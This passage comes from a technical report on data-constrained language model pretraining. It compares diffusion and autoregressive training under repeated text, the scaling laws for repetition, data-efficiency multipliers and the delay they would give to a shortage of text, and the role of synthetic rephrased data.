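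### Why the crossover recedes as datasets grow

The compute for a single compute-optimal pass grows as the square of the dataset's size, because the model grows along with the text. The crossover compute grows faster, with an exponent above 2. When the dataset grows tenfold, compute-optimal training needs 100 times the compute and the crossover needs 149 times. If the model grows in proportion to the text, the difference has to come from extra passes, and the number of passes rises by about half for every tenfold increase in text. Between 100 million and 15 trillion tokens, the table's ratio of crossover compute to compute-optimal compute rises about eightfold.

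The exponent matters less than the starting point, though. If the exponent were exactly 2 and the law were right at 100 million tokens, a crossover on 15 trillion tokens would still take about 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times Grok 4's compute, because the ratio is already 16,000 for the smallest dataset in the table. Grok 4's compute would be enough only if the exponent were about 1.36 or lower.

### Crossovers at less compute than the law predicts

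The fit covers datasets of 25, 50 and 100 million tokens, a fourfold range. Applying it to 15 trillion tokens means extrapolating to 150,000 times the largest of these datasets, and Prabhudesai and colleagues list the narrow range among their limitations.

Their own larger run suggests that the law somewhat overestimates the compute needed. For 500 million tokens, the law predicts a crossover at 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, but the diffusion model they trained on that much text used about 9 × 10^20 FLOP and beat the autoregressive model on seven of nine benchmarks. The experiments by Ni and colleagues are a harder test because they use much larger datasets. In the table, the observed figure is the total compute of a run in which diffusion did better, so the actual crossover was at or below it.

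| Unique tokens | Predicted crossover (FLOP) | Observed by (FLOP) | Prediction too high by at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion (web) | 1.6 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^20 | 3 times |
| 1 billion (web) | 7 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^20 | 12 times |
| 1.5 billion (web) | 1.7 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^20 | 30 times |
| 10 billion (code) | 1 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 70 times |

The discrepancy grows with the size of the dataset, which is a reason to doubt an extrapolation. But the two groups measured different things, and some of the differences make these crossovers look earlier than they should.

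The most important difference is which autoregressive model is compared with diffusion. The law uses the best one, of any size, that can be trained with a given amount of compute. The code experiment used one with the same 1.7 billion parameters as the diffusion model and trained it for the same 150 or so passes over the text, which was far too many for it. Against a better-chosen autoregressive model, diffusion would have needed longer to catch up, and on some tests it might not have caught up at all.

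Using code instead of web text probably had a similar effect. Chai and Xiong trained small autoregressive models separately on seven kinds of text and found that repetition did more harm with the more predictable kinds. After 16 epochs, the loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. A diffusion model can therefore more easily outperform an autoregressive model trained repeatedly on code than one trained repeatedly on prose.

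The effect of measuring benchmarks instead of loss is less clear. In the code experiment, the autoregressive model's validation loss began to rise early, while its benchmark scores held up for much longer, so diffusion would probably have overtaken it sooner on loss than it did on benchmarks. But the reported diffusion loss is an upper bound, which delays any crossover measured on loss. The timing of the crossover also differed between the two sets of programming problems.

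Both groups used a weight decay of 0.1, so weight decay can't explain why they disagree. That setting probably led both to place the crossover too early. When Xu and colleagues regularised both kinds of model strongly, diffusion never clearly moved ahead, and there may be no critical compute for models trained this way.

The law probably overestimates the crossover compute for large datasets, but by less than a factor of 70. Even if we divide its predictions by 70, the crossover is at about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10^30 FLOP for 100 trillion, or 240 and 15,000 times Grok 4's compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach the first figure three to four years after Grok 4 and the second after about six. Chip supply is not growing fast enough to sustain that pace for long.

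### Single-pass laws and the demand for text

The critical-compute law applies to repeated text. Two other groups have worked out how a diffusion developer should divide compute between model size and text when fresh text is plentiful. Their results show whether switching to diffusion would raise or lower the demand for text before developers start repeating it.

In October 2025, Ni, Liu and colleagues in the Singapore group published *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, which presents Quokka, a diffusion counterpart to the Chinchilla law. They trained masked diffusion models of up to 11 billion parameters for a single pass over the training text, at nine compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP, and looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each budget. They found that model size and text should grow at almost the same rate, as in the Chinchilla law, but that the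 best diffusion models are smaller and use more text. One likely reason is that a diffusion model predicts only about half of the tokens in each pass.

Quokka's main estimate is that diffusion needs 2 to 5 times as much text as autoregressive training with the same compute. It also gives a range of 2.2 to 6.7, which comes from writing the optimal amount of text as D = k × C^b, where C is compute, and comparing values of k. Two fits to the diffusion runs gave k = 4.1 and 7.7, while two of Chinchilla's fits gave 1.88 and 1.15, so the ratios are 4.1/1.88 = 2.2 and 7.7/1.15 = 6.7. But b also differs slightly between fits, and at large budgets small differences in b change the answer considerably. At 10^26 FLOP, Quokka's two fits give 33 and 43 trillion tokens, compared with 18 trillion for an autoregressive model at 20 tokens per parameter. That is about a factor of two, roughly as much as training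 sets grow in a year on the forecasters' trend.

A December 2025 study points the other way, mainly for another type of diffusion, uniform diffusion, in which the training program replaces words with random other words instead of hiding them. "The ferry leaves at noon" might become "The ferry lamp at noon", and the model has to work out which word is wrong and what it should be. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues at ETH Zürich (2025) compared masked diffusion, uniform diffusion and three mixtures of the two in 510 runs, with models of 25 to 570 million parameters. They also tuned the batch size and learning rate, which earlier studies had mostly held fixed. For every type, model size needed to grow faster than the amount of text, most of all for uniform diffusion, perhaps because its harder task takes a more capable model.

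| Single-pass law | Text grows as compute to the power | Increase in text when compute grows 100-fold | Text at 10^26 FLOP (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.50 | 10 times | 18 |
| Quokka, first fit | 0.486 | 9.4 times | 33 |
| Quokka, second fit | 0.50 | 10 times | 43 |
| Masked diffusion, Zürich | 0.434 | 7.4 times | |
| Uniform diffusion, Zürich | 0.411 | 6.6 times | about 8 |

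The last figure is a rough extrapolation. To check their law, von Rütte and colleagues trained a uniform diffusion model with 10 billion parameters on about 180 billion tokens, using 10^22 FLOP. Its loss was close to the prediction, even though it used 50 times as much compute as the runs used to fit the law. If that balance of model size and training text was close to optimal, and the number of tokens needed keeps growing as compute to the power of 0.411 for another factor of 10,000, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need about 8 trillion tokens, less than half the autoregressive figure.

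Uniform diffusion may not save this much, because the powers vary a lot between studies, even for ordinary autoregressive models. The Zürich group lists autoregressive powers from three other teams that range from 0.476 to 0.536. A fourth team trained both kinds of model under the same conditions and got 0.366 for masked diffusion and 0.356 for autoregressive models. The low powers may therefore be due more to the set-up than to diffusion. Quokka's power for masked diffusion, 0.486, also differs from Zürich's 0.434, and the Zürich group suggests that training settings or data could be responsible.

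Needing less text also helps little if the model is worse. In a comparison at 1 billion parameters and 96 billion tokens, Ni and colleagues found uniform diffusion clearly worse than masked diffusion on every measure, although they used only an approximate loss for uniform diffusion. The Zürich group found a smaller gap that narrowed with scale, from 3.2% of the loss at 10^18 FLOP to 1.7% at 10^21. Its models never completed a full pass over their text, so the advantage of uniform diffusion under heavy repetition is untested.

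### How much extra compute diffusion needs

Published estimates of diffusion's extra training compute range from about 9 to more than 100 times, largely because they measure different things. The lower estimates, up to about 18 times, are for reaching the same loss on fresh text. The higher estimates, 29 times from Prabhudesai and colleagues and at least 100 times from Ni and colleagues, compare the compute at which each kind of model performs best on a small repeated dataset.

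The Zürich study is more optimistic about diffusion on fresh text. Von Rütte and colleagues argue that the often-quoted 16-fold estimate depends on fixed training settings and on a fit that let loss fall to zero, and they found that their largest model matched the scaling trend of DeepSeek's autoregressive models. But the two sets of models used different text and tokenisers. The diffusion loss also included cases where the model was given the start of the text, so it isn't directly comparable with an autoregressive loss. The matched runs by Wang, He and colleagues are better evidence. In those runs the compute gap was 12.8-fold with exact scoring, which suggests that it is still more than tenfold, at least at compute budgets near 10^20 FLOP.

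To close that gap, a diffusion model with 12.8 times the compute, divided as Quokka recommends, would process about eight times as many tokens as the autoregressive model and have 1.6 times as many parameters. If no fresh text is available, this takes about eight passes over the same dataset, which diffusion models appear to tolerate easily, so they wouldn't need more unique text. However, all the extra compute would only bring them level with an autoregressive model that made a single pass, and that model can also improve by repeating text.

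### A conflicting law for repeated diffusion training

The Quokka study also includes a law for repeated text, which Ni and colleagues fitted to more than 20,000 small diffusion runs. Unlike the formula behind the critical-compute law, it allows the loss to rise again. Its effective data is

D' = U × E^1.49 × exp(−((E − 1)/E_p)^0.40)

where E is the number of epochs. The middle factor is the benefit of repetition and the last is the penalty for overfitting. The scale E_p increases with the amount of unique text and decreases with model size, so large models on little text overfit first. For each dataset, the law gives the model size and number of epochs with the lowest loss, beyond which more compute does harm.

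| Unique tokens | Best model size | Best number of epochs | Compute at the best point (FLOP) | Critical compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95 million | 356 | 2 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^19 |
| 10 billion | 518 million | 910 | 3 × 10^22 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 10 trillion | 8.7 billion | 2,947 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3.5 × 10^30 |
| 100 trillion | 20 billion | 4,715 | 6 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^32 |

The two laws can't both be right. In every row, diffusion reaches its best loss with less compute than it would need to catch up with autoregressive models under the critical-compute law. Together, the laws would rule out a crossover for any of these datasets, yet both groups observed crossovers on small datasets. At 10 billion tokens, Quokka fits the evidence better, because it puts the best loss at about twice the compute of the code run, and the model in that run was still improving when training stopped.

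At web scale, however, Quokka's repetition law gives impossible answers. For 20 billion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, its formula makes two epochs worth 2.5 times as much as one, so the second pass would be worth more than fresh text. At the recommended 4,715 epochs, it predicts a loss of about 0.3, far below the 1.87 that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated as the lowest possible loss on text from the same web collection. Ni and colleagues warn that such low losses may be unattainable, and that the fit tends to recommend too many epochs and too small a model. The figure of 6 × 10^28 FLOP for 100 trillion tokens is no more trustworthy than the critical-compute law's estimate, though it is much more encouraging for diffusion.

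### Doubts about the form of repetition laws

More runs alone wouldn't fix the critical-compute law, because the formula it uses for autoregressive models has the wrong shape to represent overfitting. Chai and Xiong compared repeated runs with single passes over the same text and found that about a quarter of the repeated runs did end up worse. They got a much better fit by counting repeated tokens in full and adding a separate cost:

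extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (E − 1) × N/U

Here N is the number of parameters and the loss is in bits per byte. The penalty rises with each extra epoch and falls with the amount of unique text per parameter. Adding a penalty term of this kind reduced the typical error of the whole law from 13% to 3%.

A scaling law with the wrong shape also leads to poor choices of model size and number of epochs. Lovelace and colleagues used three laws to find the best autoregressive model for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, then trained all three models. The Chinchilla law gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and that model reached a perplexity of 20.4. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, for a perplexity of 19.3. The team's own law, which includes an overfitting penalty, gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, which lowered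 perplexity to 17.7. An autoregressive developer with plenty of compute can therefore do better than Muennighoff's formula suggests, so the true crossover with diffusion is at higher compute.

Regularisation further raises the compute that diffusion would need to gain an advantage. Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 instead of 0.1 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Diffusion models seem to benefit less from regularisation. When Ni and colleagues removed weight decay from models trained for 96 epochs, the autoregressive model became much worse, while the diffusion model hardly changed.

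Another problem is that most of these laws treat model size and text as separate terms. In the Chinchilla law, going from 100 to 400 million unique tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. Xu and colleagues found that large models benefit more, as one would expect, since a small model can't absorb the extra text. Their alternative, called SoftQ, treats size and text as two parts of one bottleneck:

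L = E₀ + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

E₀ is the lowest possible loss, and the other letters except N and U are fitted constants. The first term inside the brackets dominates when the model is small, so extra text hardly matters, while the second dominates when the model is large. The team fitted SoftQ to runs on 100 to 300 million tokens and used it to predict the loss on 400 million. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with about 0.03 for both the Chinchilla law and the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues.

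SoftQ describes the best loss that a well-tuned autoregressive model can reach regardless of compute, so it can't produce a crossover by itself. It also fails at web scale, where it predicts a loss of about 1.0 for an infinitely large model trained on 15 trillion tokens, again far below the estimated unpredictability of text. A better critical-compute law would require fitting one formula of this newer kind to matched autoregressive and diffusion runs, which none of these groups has done.

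Small runs can also be misleading about how often to repeat text. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that models with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes over a collection of mathematical and scientific text than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 did, with half the training. Their models were all autoregressive, but the autoregressive half of the critical-compute law depends on this kind of extrapolation from small models.

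Chai and Xiong's results allow a rough estimate of how much compute an autoregressive developer can use before more stops helping. On 500 million unique tokens, their best model had 164 million parameters and trained for 5.3 epochs, using about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Beyond that, larger models and longer training both raised the loss. If the best number of epochs and the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed the same for larger datasets, the limit for 15 trillion tokens would be about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, four times Grok 4's compute. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout, so a well-regularised model should be able to use more. By this estimate, a developer with that much text and today's largest compute budget could still improve an autoregressive model by using more compute.

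## How far a more data-efficient objective would move the date

None of these studies converts a data-efficiency multiplier into years, so the calculation here is original. It uses only two growth rates and a logarithm.

Suppose that demand for text grows by d orders of magnitude a year and the effective stock by s. The gap between them then closes by d − s each year. A method that multiplies the effective stock by m widens the gap by log10(m), so demand catches up later by

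delay in years = log10(m) / (d − s)

Villalobos and colleagues found that training datasets have historically grown by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. Doubling the stock of text adds 0.30 orders of magnitude, so if that trend continues and the stock doesn't otherwise grow, it delays the date by 0.30/0.38, or about 0.8 years. Doubling it again adds only another 0.8 years, so even large multipliers give modest delays.

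The formula roughly reproduces two results from the forecasters' full model. Overtraining by a factor of 5 raises demand by a factor of √5, which brings the date forward by 0.9 years under the formula and by about a year in the full model. Adding all the text on closed platforms would multiply the raw stock by 3 to 6, depending on the estimate used for the indexed web. This delays the date by 1.3 to 2.0 years under the formula and by about a year and a half in the full model.

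### Years gained from each multiplier

The table gives the delay in years for four rates at which training sets might grow, with a flat stock.

| Multiplier | What it compares | 3.7 times a year | 2.4 times a year | 2.2 times a year | 1.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Diffusion with a well-tuned autoregressive model, at best | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.3 | A well-tuned autoregressive model with and without masked inputs | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
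| 2.29 | Autoregressive models with tuned and ordinary weight decay | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | Diffusion with a weakly regularised autoregressive model | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 5.17 | Tuned autoregressive ensembles with ordinary models | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 100 epochs with 4 (not a valid multiplier) | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The forecast used a growth rate of 2.4 times a year for training datasets, and Epoch AI's current estimate is 3.7. The compute-optimal rate is 2.2 if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and 1.6 if it grows only as fast as chip sales.

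The slowest rate could become realistic within a few years. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole. Once they hold a much larger share of the world's compute, their growth will depend more on total chip production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes. Slow growth in demand for data would delay the shortage even without a more efficient objective, and it would also increase the number of years that any given gain in data efficiency adds.

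Growth in the stock of text matters much less. Kim and colleagues assume that web text grows by 3% a year, and the forecasters allow for up to 10%. At 10%, the delay from a threefold multiplier rises only from 1.3 to 1.4 years on the forecast's trend, though it rises from 2.4 to 3.0 years at the slowest rate of demand.

The formula treats a better method as a single step, but steady progress would slow the growth in demand for unique text. If demand grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, it rises from 36 trillion tokens to 400 trillion in 2.7 years. If developers also learned to use text 30% more efficiently every year, the rise would take 3.9 years. That delay is nearly as long as the one from a single threefold improvement. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, but they don't know how much of this comes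 from better use of data.

### Which multipliers fit the forecast

The forecast already accounts for training on repeated text, so any further multiplier can come only from a comparison with an autoregressive model that is also trained on repeated text.

The threefold figure from Ni and colleagues meets this condition, because their autoregressive model trained on its text 64 times. If the same ratio held for the whole web, the median date would move from 2028 to 2029.

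The 25-fold figure doesn't measure how much less text a diffusion model needs than an autoregressive one. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that repeated text stays nearly as useful as fresh text for 100 epochs in diffusion models, and the figure divides that by the usual 4 epochs for autoregressive models. Each number compares repeated text with fresh text for the same kind of model.

Suppose a diffusion model needs eight fresh tokens to learn what an autoregressive model learns from one. By the repetition formula, training a diffusion model for a hundred epochs would match training it once on 91 times as much unique text, or training an autoregressive model once on only about 11 times as much. Nobody has measured this eight-to-one ratio under heavy repetition, and it probably depends on the type of diffusion.

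On fresh text, Wang and colleagues found a compute gap of 12.8 times for standard masked diffusion. The gap falls to 7.8 times for an encoder–decoder model that writes in blocks of 32 tokens and uses diffusion only within each block, and to 3.0 times with blocks of 4. But smaller blocks make the model more like an autoregressive one, so it may also lose some of its tolerance for repeated text.

Multipliers from different experiments can't be combined either. Multiplying Kim's 2.29 for tuned weight decay by Ni's 3 for diffusion would give almost 7, but both methods correct overfitting in a weakly regularised model, so the product would count the same improvement twice. Dividing 3 by 2.29 gives 1.3, which matches Xu and colleagues' figure for masked inputs only by coincidence. Ni's group matched the benchmark scores of two models with 1 billion parameters, whereas the other two groups compared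 estimated losses for infinitely large models.

Xu's retest with strong weight decay is the best evidence for the effect of changing the objective alone. On the reading most favourable to diffusion, its lead is equivalent to having about a tenth more text, which would delay the date by six weeks on the forecast's trend. The multiplier of 1.3 in the second row applies to a developer who keeps the autoregressive model and borrows only the masking, and it would delay the date by between three and four months. These multipliers were measured on at most 400 million unique tokens, so applying them to the web assumes they stay constant up to a vastly larger scale.

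### The gain depends on many epochs

The next table uses the repetition formula to give effective data as a multiple of the unique tokens U, with a constant of 15 for autoregressive models and 494 for diffusion models. It also shows how much compute the training would take on 100 trillion unique tokens, roughly the forecasters' estimate of how much good web text exists.

| Epochs | Autoregressive, R = 15 | Masked diffusion, R = 494 | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on the largest known data centre |
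|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 U | 5.0 U | 1.5 × 10^28 | 9.5 months |
| 20 | 12 U | 20 U | 6 × 10^28 | 3 years |
| 100 | 16 U | 91 U | 3 × 10^29 | 16 years |

At five epochs, about what the forecast assumes, the two columns differ by a tenth. That difference would delay the shortage by about six weeks if the columns measured the same thing. They don't, and the diffusion model would actually be well behind because it learns less from fresh text.

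The compute columns assume a model with 5 trillion parameters, the compute-optimal size for a single autoregressive pass over this much text. Training it for 100 epochs would take 600 times Grok 4's compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will reach that level about four years after Grok 4. If it grows only 2.5 times a year, that will take about seven years. A model a tenth of the size would need a tenth of the compute, but it would learn less from the text.

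The last column uses SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI rates as equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Five epochs would take slightly longer than that, so completing close to 100 epochs within nine months would require far larger data centres.

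A hundred epochs would probably not be enough to reach the crossover. Even if the critical-compute law's prediction is 70 times too high, the crossover for this much text takes 25 times the compute of the 100-epoch run. The threefold multiplier, which would delay the date by 1.3 years, therefore can't be achieved for the whole web until compute has grown much further.

A developer with that much compute could also keep the same objective and repeat text more often. Raising the forecast's repetition factor from about 4 to 15, the most the forecasters thought possible, would delay the shortage by 1.5 years. That is slightly longer than the delay from diffusion's threefold gain, though later measurements make 15 look optimistic.

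### Longer training for autoregressive models

The autoregressive column in the last table leaves out overfitting. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, show how much depends on whether developers adjust their settings as they scale up. They trained autoregressive models on up to 400 million unique tokens, then used the results to plan larger runs. Under an earlier recipe that kept weight decay and learning rate fixed, the predicted loss on 100 million tokens fell to 3.35 at around 10^19 FLOP and then rose.

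Their own recipe scales weight decay with the number of epochs raised to the power of 0.66, so a model trained for 100 epochs needs about seven times as much weight decay as one trained for 5. It also uses large compute budgets for ensembles. The loss fell to 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and below 3.20 at 10^20. A developer with spare compute can therefore keep improving autoregressive models for longer than fixed settings suggest, at least on small datasets.

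Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, got a similar result by changing the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update of its weights. Small batches make the updates noisier, which probably limits overfitting. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 1 billion unique tokens, cutting the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.12 to 2.98 and raised the best number of epochs from 8 to 20. Min then repacked the documents into new sequences for every epoch and applied weight decay to the model's table of token representations, which raised the best number of epochs to 32, and to 240 for a model a tenth of the size.

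These numbers mark the point where more training stops helping. They don't translate directly into a larger repetition constant, because that depends on how much each pass over the data helps. They do show that long training can also help non-diffusion models.

Small batches also make training slow, because each update has to wait for the one before it, and extra chips can speed up individual updates only to a point. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years to get close to its best loss. The estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from at most 3 billion unique tokens, but it suggests that time could limit repetition even for a developer with plenty of chips. A developer with less time would do better with larger batches, though the loss would be higher. None of the diffusion studies tested whether diffusion models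 also do best with small batches on repeated text.

### Compared with the uncertainty in the forecast

If the forecasters' trend holds, the threefold multiplier moves the date by about a fifth of their six-year range. Moving it by the full six years would take a multiplier of about 190.

Other uncertainties affect the date more than the gain from diffusion does. The 90% interval for the effective stock, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, corresponds to a 2.6-year range of dates by the same formula. The growth rate matters more. Starting from 36 trillion tokens at the end of 2026, training sets would reach 400 trillion in late 2028 at the fastest rate in the table of delays and in early 2032 at the slowest. If the shortage came a year later than expected, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a better training objective was the reason.

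Developers can also get more text by filtering less strictly. Keeping 40% of deduplicated web text (the top of the forecasters' range) instead of 20% would double the stock and make it last 0.8 years longer. The added text would be worse, but there is some evidence that having more text can make up for its lower quality.

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Apple, compares narrow and broad selections of high-quality web text, each mixed with ordinary web text. After 30 billion tokens of training, a model that used roughly the best tenth had a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for one that used only the best hundredth. The narrower selection had only 26 million tokens, so the model repeated it many times. At the four or five epochs that developers might consider for the whole web, a broader selection would help less.

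### Domains where text is already scarce

Some kinds of text are already in short supply. Ni and colleagues put clinical records, robotics logs and collections of text in small languages at around half a billion tokens each, and good code in some programming languages at around 10 billion. The date formula doesn't apply to these, but a multiplier would still allow a better model now. If the threefold figure held, half a billion tokens of clinical records would be as useful to a diffusion model as 1.5 billion would be to an autoregressive one.

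The compute is also within the budget of many companies and some universities. Under the critical-compute law, reaching the crossover for half a billion tokens takes a 300,000th of Grok 4's compute.

However, developers usually mix scarce text with plentiful general text, which they don't need to repeat. For instance, if a 50-billion-token run draws a fifth of its tokens from a collection of 500 million Swahili tokens, the model goes through that collection 20 times. The other four fifths are always new text, which acts as a regulariser.

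Sedova and colleagues tested this in more than 2,000 autoregressive runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The scarce text included German, French, Swahili and mathematics. The best number of repetitions rose with training length and reached 15 to 20, far above the usual advice of about four. Larger models overfitted the scarce text sooner but still reached a lower loss on it.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), a team at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, found much lower limits in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. The best number of repetitions within a mixture was about 5 for mathematics and lower for code, Wikipedia and medical text, and it hardly changed with the amount of unique text. One possible reason for the disagreement is that unique domain text made up 2.5% to 10% of all training tokens in these runs, a much larger share than in many of Sedova's.

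Sedova's group also found that larger models should repeat scarce text less, while Li's group found that they should repeat it slightly more. Li's group increased the total training text in proportion to model size, as developers usually do. When they kept the total fixed, larger models did better with fewer repetitions, as in other studies.

It is hard to predict which domains can be repeated most in training. Li's group found that more predictable text (text with a lower loss) could be repeated more often. Chai and Xiong found the opposite when they trained small models on one kind of text at a time. Li's result comes from only four domains, so it may not hold for clinical notes or small languages.

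Autoregressive methods can also save a lot of specialised text. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. With smaller batches, repetition and an ensemble of eight models, the average score on three mathematics tests rose from 30.6% to 40.6%. An ordinary run on the full collection of 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The team calls this a 17.5-fold data saving, but the ordinary runs used another group's settings, and smaller batches alone accounted for almost 4 of the 10 points gained. The original model had also already learned from a large amount of general text.

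The matched diffusion experiments each used a single body of web text or code, so they don't show whether diffusion keeps its advantage when fresh general text already limits overfitting. That advantage would probably shrink, as it did with stronger weight decay. Diffusion may help more where general text helps little, plausibly with robotics logs. Prabhudesai and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to robotics and healthcare, but they trained only on web text.

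## Experiments with synthetic text and what they mean for diffusion training

Developers who run short of human text can also train on synthetic text, which a model or another program writes. Some already use a lot of it. Arcee AI's supplier, for example, generated 8 trillion tokens. Synthetic text could weaken the case for diffusion. Rewriting a document gives a model new versions of the same material, much as random masking does, so the gains from the two may overlap. A developer with more text of any kind also has less need for a method that works best with heavy repetition.

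### Where synthetic text gets its content

| Kind | How developers make it | Source of its content |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased documents | A model rewrites a document, for example as an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers | The document, plus anything the rewriter adds |
| Newly generated text | A model writes a textbook chapter or a story from a few keywords | The generator's own training text |
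| Self-distillation | A model writes freely, and a new model of the same size trains on the result | The text that both models train on |
| Machine-checked problems | A model attempts a task in mathematics or programming, and a program checks the answer | The attempts and the results of the checks |

Only machine-checked problems can add information that nobody has written down. For example, running code shows whether it works. Checks like this suit mathematics, programming and the use of software tools, but not history or medicine, so they can't replace the web's range of subjects.

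The other three kinds present old information in new forms. Rewriting "The ferry leaves at noon" as "Departure is at 12:00" adds no information about the ferry. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing a text can't add information about the world to it. Rewriting can still help, because a model doesn't learn everything a text contains. A rewriter with a large training set of its own can also bring in outside facts. These may be new to the model in training, but they came from public human text already included in the forecast.

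### Rephrasing compared with repetition

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has compared training on rephrased text with training on repeated text. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model with a trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained an early version of this model on encyclopedia text in three ways and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

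| Training text | Passes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8 |
| Rephrased once | 10 | 27.4 |
| Rephrased ten times | 1 | 28.9 |

With roughly the same amount of training, ten different versions beat ten passes over the original by 5.2 points, but rephrasing the text once brought 3.6 of those points. Variety therefore seems to explain less of the gain than the new style or the knowledge the rewriter added, and the random masking in diffusion training offers only variety.

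For its full training run, Moonshot rephrased each body of text at most twice. It lists factual errors, unintended toxicity and the difficulty of working at large scale among the unsolved problems.

The Stanford group behind the weight-decay experiments has since measured the gain from rephrasing as an equivalent amount of human text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a much stronger model, rewrite each of 164,000 documents as a Wikipedia article up to 32 times. With 32 versions, the loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text. This took about 3.7 billion synthetic tokens, 18 times the amount of real text, and further versions would probably have added little.

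Arranging the synthetic text differently helped more. The multiplier rose to 1.64 when the team joined all the versions of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, and to 1.80 when they split the original into pieces and inserted generated explanations of how each piece led to the next. They attribute much of the improvement to longer training, since the best number of passes over the real text rose from 16 to 32.

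The baseline in these experiments already had well-tuned weight decay, so the multipliers don't include gains from fixing a poorly tuned baseline. If training datasets grow as forecast, a multiplier of 1.48 would delay the shortage by about five months and 1.80 by about eight. Both multipliers are larger than the 1.3 that Xu's group estimated for masked inputs. But Meta trained Llama 3.1 on trillions of tokens, so part of the gain may come from knowledge outside the 200 million tokens.

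### The best share of synthetic text

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. For web pages rewritten in clear prose, the best share of the mixture was about 30% at nearly every scale. With a third of the text rephrased, models trained on large amounts of data reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages brought no such advantage.

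Newly generated textbooks were less useful. Models trained only on them had a notably higher loss, and in small runs the best share of textbooks in the training data was often below 5%.

The speed-up overstates how much rephrasing would extend the forecast's stock of text. Kang's group used unfiltered web pages, so rewriting partly served as a quality filter, which the forecast already assumes developers use. They also never ran out of fresh text to train on. However, rewriting might make some of the pages that filters reject usable. The forecasters expect developers to discard most web text, so this could add a lot of text.

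Kang's group got better results with an 8-billion-parameter rewriter than with a 3-billion one, but no further improvement with a 70-billion one. The method of rewriting also matters. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-preparation company DatologyAI, compares the company's rephrased text with Nemotron-Synth, another synthetic dataset. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters scored 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points higher on average when trained on DatologyAI's text.

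None of these estimates counts the compute spent on rewriting. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included it in their budget:

compute = 6ND + 4 × N_r × R × D

N is the number of parameters in the model being trained, D is the number of training tokens, R is the share of those tokens that are rewritten, and N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter. The second term covers processing the source document and generating the new one, each of which takes two operations per parameter per token.

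As the trained model grows, rewriting takes up a smaller part of the compute. The best share for general text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22 FLOP, close to Kang's figure. To test the prediction, Roberts's group trained a 22-billion-parameter model using text from a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter. By the formula, rewriting added less than 2% to the training compute. The model's average loss was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model trained on human text alone, but the gain was very uneven.

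| Test text | Human text only | 32% rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 1.106 | 0.694 |
| Reddit forums | 1.089 | 1.022 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 |
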